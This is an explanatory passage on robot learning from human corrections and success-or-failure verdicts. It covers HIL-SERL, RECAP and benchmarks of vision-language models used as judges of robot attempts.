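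The tasks included fitting a memory card, assembling a shelf and using two arms to thread a belt over pulleys. After training, the robots succeeded in all 100 trials of every individual task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, and the belt took 6. Robots that only imitated people, mostly with the same number of corrections, succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average and took almost twice as long per attempt.

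For three of the tasks, the researchers removed parts of the human input:

| What the robot learned from | Fitting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success signal and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of people, without a success signal | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

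In the first two tasks, even ten times the usual number of demonstrations could not replace corrections, because a demonstrator rarely gets into the situations that a half-trained robot does.

A correction also conveys more information than a scolding. If an arm can move in six independent ways, with ten settings for each, it has a million possible movements at every moment. A person who moves the arm correctly picks out one of them, which can convey up to 20 bits, while pressing "bad" rules out one movement and perhaps its neighbours, and conveys at most one bit. Successive movements resemble each other, so a long correction carries less than 20 bits per movement, but the advantage is still large.

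Unlike scolding, a correction can also put the robot in a position it would rarely reach on its own, such as in front of the slot with the card correctly lined up. A beginner robot with a one-in-ten chance of getting through each stage of a four-stage task would finish, on average, once in 10,000 attempts, and until its first success the success signal would never vary. If the operator guided it through the first three stages, it would finish one attempt in ten and have successes to learn from.

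If the operator helps too much and keeps guiding the robot all the way to success, the program learns to value the situations in which the operator took over, even though the robot could not have finished from there by itself. Luo and colleagues found that it worked better to give short, specific corrections and let the robot explore alone between them.

Later systems have kept this arrangement. *ReF-HIL* (2026) changes how the program values actions close to the operator's, but training on each of five real tasks still began with 20 demonstrations and continued with corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises such systems for using reinforcement learning to learn a whole task from start to finish, and for not explicitly accounting for changes in what the cameras see. It also notes that researchers have begun to use human corrections on robots that already have broad training.

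### Verdicts on whole attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, did this with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) then improved it with a method called RECAP, described in *π\*0.6*. The robot attempts a task repeatedly, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and expert operators sometimes step in to correct the robot.

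The robot receives 50 commands a second, so a single verdict on a 200-second attempt has to cover 10,000 commands. The ratio is the same when a language model receives one verdict on a long reasoning problem. RECAP spreads the verdict over the attempt with a second network, which learns from past attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.

Suppose this network predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has come 70 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, so its actions have an advantage of +20. If the second prediction were 390, the advantage would be −40. RECAP labels actions as positive when their advantage exceeds a threshold and as negative otherwise, except that corrections always count as positive. It trains the model on both kinds with the labels attached. In use, the model is prompted for positive actions only. COACH treated a person's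 live feedback as an advantage, whereas in RECAP the program calculates the advantage and the person only has to say whether the shirt ended up folded.

The researchers ran two rounds of practice for three of the tasks:

| Task | Human input in each round | Success after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Verdicts on 300 attempts | Over 90% |
| Assembling boxes | Verdicts on 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections | About 90% for folding the box and for labelling it |
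| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Verdicts on 600 attempts | 97% |

On the harder tasks, which also included making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robots succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except one involving a varied pile of laundry. The company got these results with its own robots and operators, and did not test whether a newcomer could reproduce them.

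The collar experiment is the clearest example of a robot improving from judgements of "success" or "failure" alone. The original model often folded the shirt with the collar facing down, and 1,200 of these judgements removed the fault without corrections or new demonstrations. The method needs little human instruction but a lot of robot time. The practice would have taken about 67 hours if every attempt had used its full 200 seconds.

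### When a person can judge but not demonstrate

Good-or-bad feedback worked for the collar because the robot could already fold shirts and sometimes got the collar right. A robot that succeeded once in a thousand attempts, at 200 seconds each, would need about 56 hours to reach its first success, and a correction would get it there much sooner.

Once a robot has some competence, judging its attempts can work better than correcting them. Amin and colleagues point out that stepping in disrupts the robot's work, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve qualities such as speed. An operator who moves the arm more slowly than the robot could is demonstrating the wrong pace. To reward a faster attempt, a person only has to time it and judge the result.

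Some tasks also happen too fast for anyone to intervene, but people can still judge the result. One of the HIL-SERL robots learned to use a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. After 30 expert demonstrations and 75 minutes of training, it succeeded every time. A robot that only imitated 50 expert demonstrations, with no feedback on its results, succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

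In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement a person would struggle to steer it through. Similarly, a robot owner who has never operated a remote-controlled arm would struggle to guide one through washing dishes, but can still tell whether the dishes are clean.

### Vision-language models as judges

Judging hundreds of attempts is dull, and many researchers now use a *vision-language model* to do it, since it can watch a recording and answer questions about it. In *FailBench*, the largest test of such models as judges across different laboratories, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether each of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources had succeeded. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies, so a model that always gives the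 same answer scores 50 per cent.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77 per cent. The models judged success well when it depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None exceeded 60 per cent on contact-heavy assembly tasks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

If errors in both directions are equally common, a verdict that is right 77 per cent of the time carries 0.22 bits of information, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time carries 0.03. A robot also needs reliable verdicts most in the assembly tasks, because almost inserting a memory card still counts as failure.

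Many of the judges' errors are systematic. The researchers read one model's reasoning and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. For example, it judged an attempt successful when a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, without settling whether the toy was inside. *RoboReward* (2026) gives similar examples from another model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave full marks to a robot that missed a drawer handle and left the drawer shut. It also gave full marks to one that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down, so a robot trained on such marks could learn to stop at that point.

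Other judges are too strict. *OSCAR* (2026) tested a vision-language model on 100 recordings of real robots, half of them successes. The model agreed with the human labels on 78. It wrongly passed only 10 per cent of the failures but missed about a third of the successes. It was instructed to report success only if the robot had fully completed the task, which may partly explain its strictness.

Even a strict automatic judge can mislead a robot that rarely succeeds. If the robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, this judge would pass about 6.6 of the successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so more than half of its praise would be for failures. If the robot succeeds half the time, 87 per cent of the praise is deserved. Automatic verdicts are therefore least reliable early in training, when the robot has the most to learn from them.

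Training models to judge robots has not solved the problem so far. All five specialist judges in *FailBench* scored below the general models they were built from, although two of the gaps were tiny. One specialist had a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent, but about 80 per cent of the attempts in its original test were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts from the same source, it labelled 58 as failures. The specialist from *RoboReward* had the smallest average error on its developers' test, ahead of GPT-5, but scored 62 per cent across the *FailBench* sources, against 68 per cent for its parent model.

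*RoboJev* (Chen, October 2026) describes a judge trained on 52,598 recorded attempts to assess whether a robot succeeded. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2 per cent on new recordings of a robot model included in its training. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the model it was built from, without the extra training.

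Navasardyan and colleagues showed the judge only the part of the picture needed to answer the question, which raised the best model's score by a modest 2.3 points. A judge for a single, narrow task is still easier to make. The classifier in HIL-SERL handles one task, on one robot, from fixed camera positions. It exceeded 95 per cent accuracy after five minutes of examples from a person who could see whether the card was in the slot.
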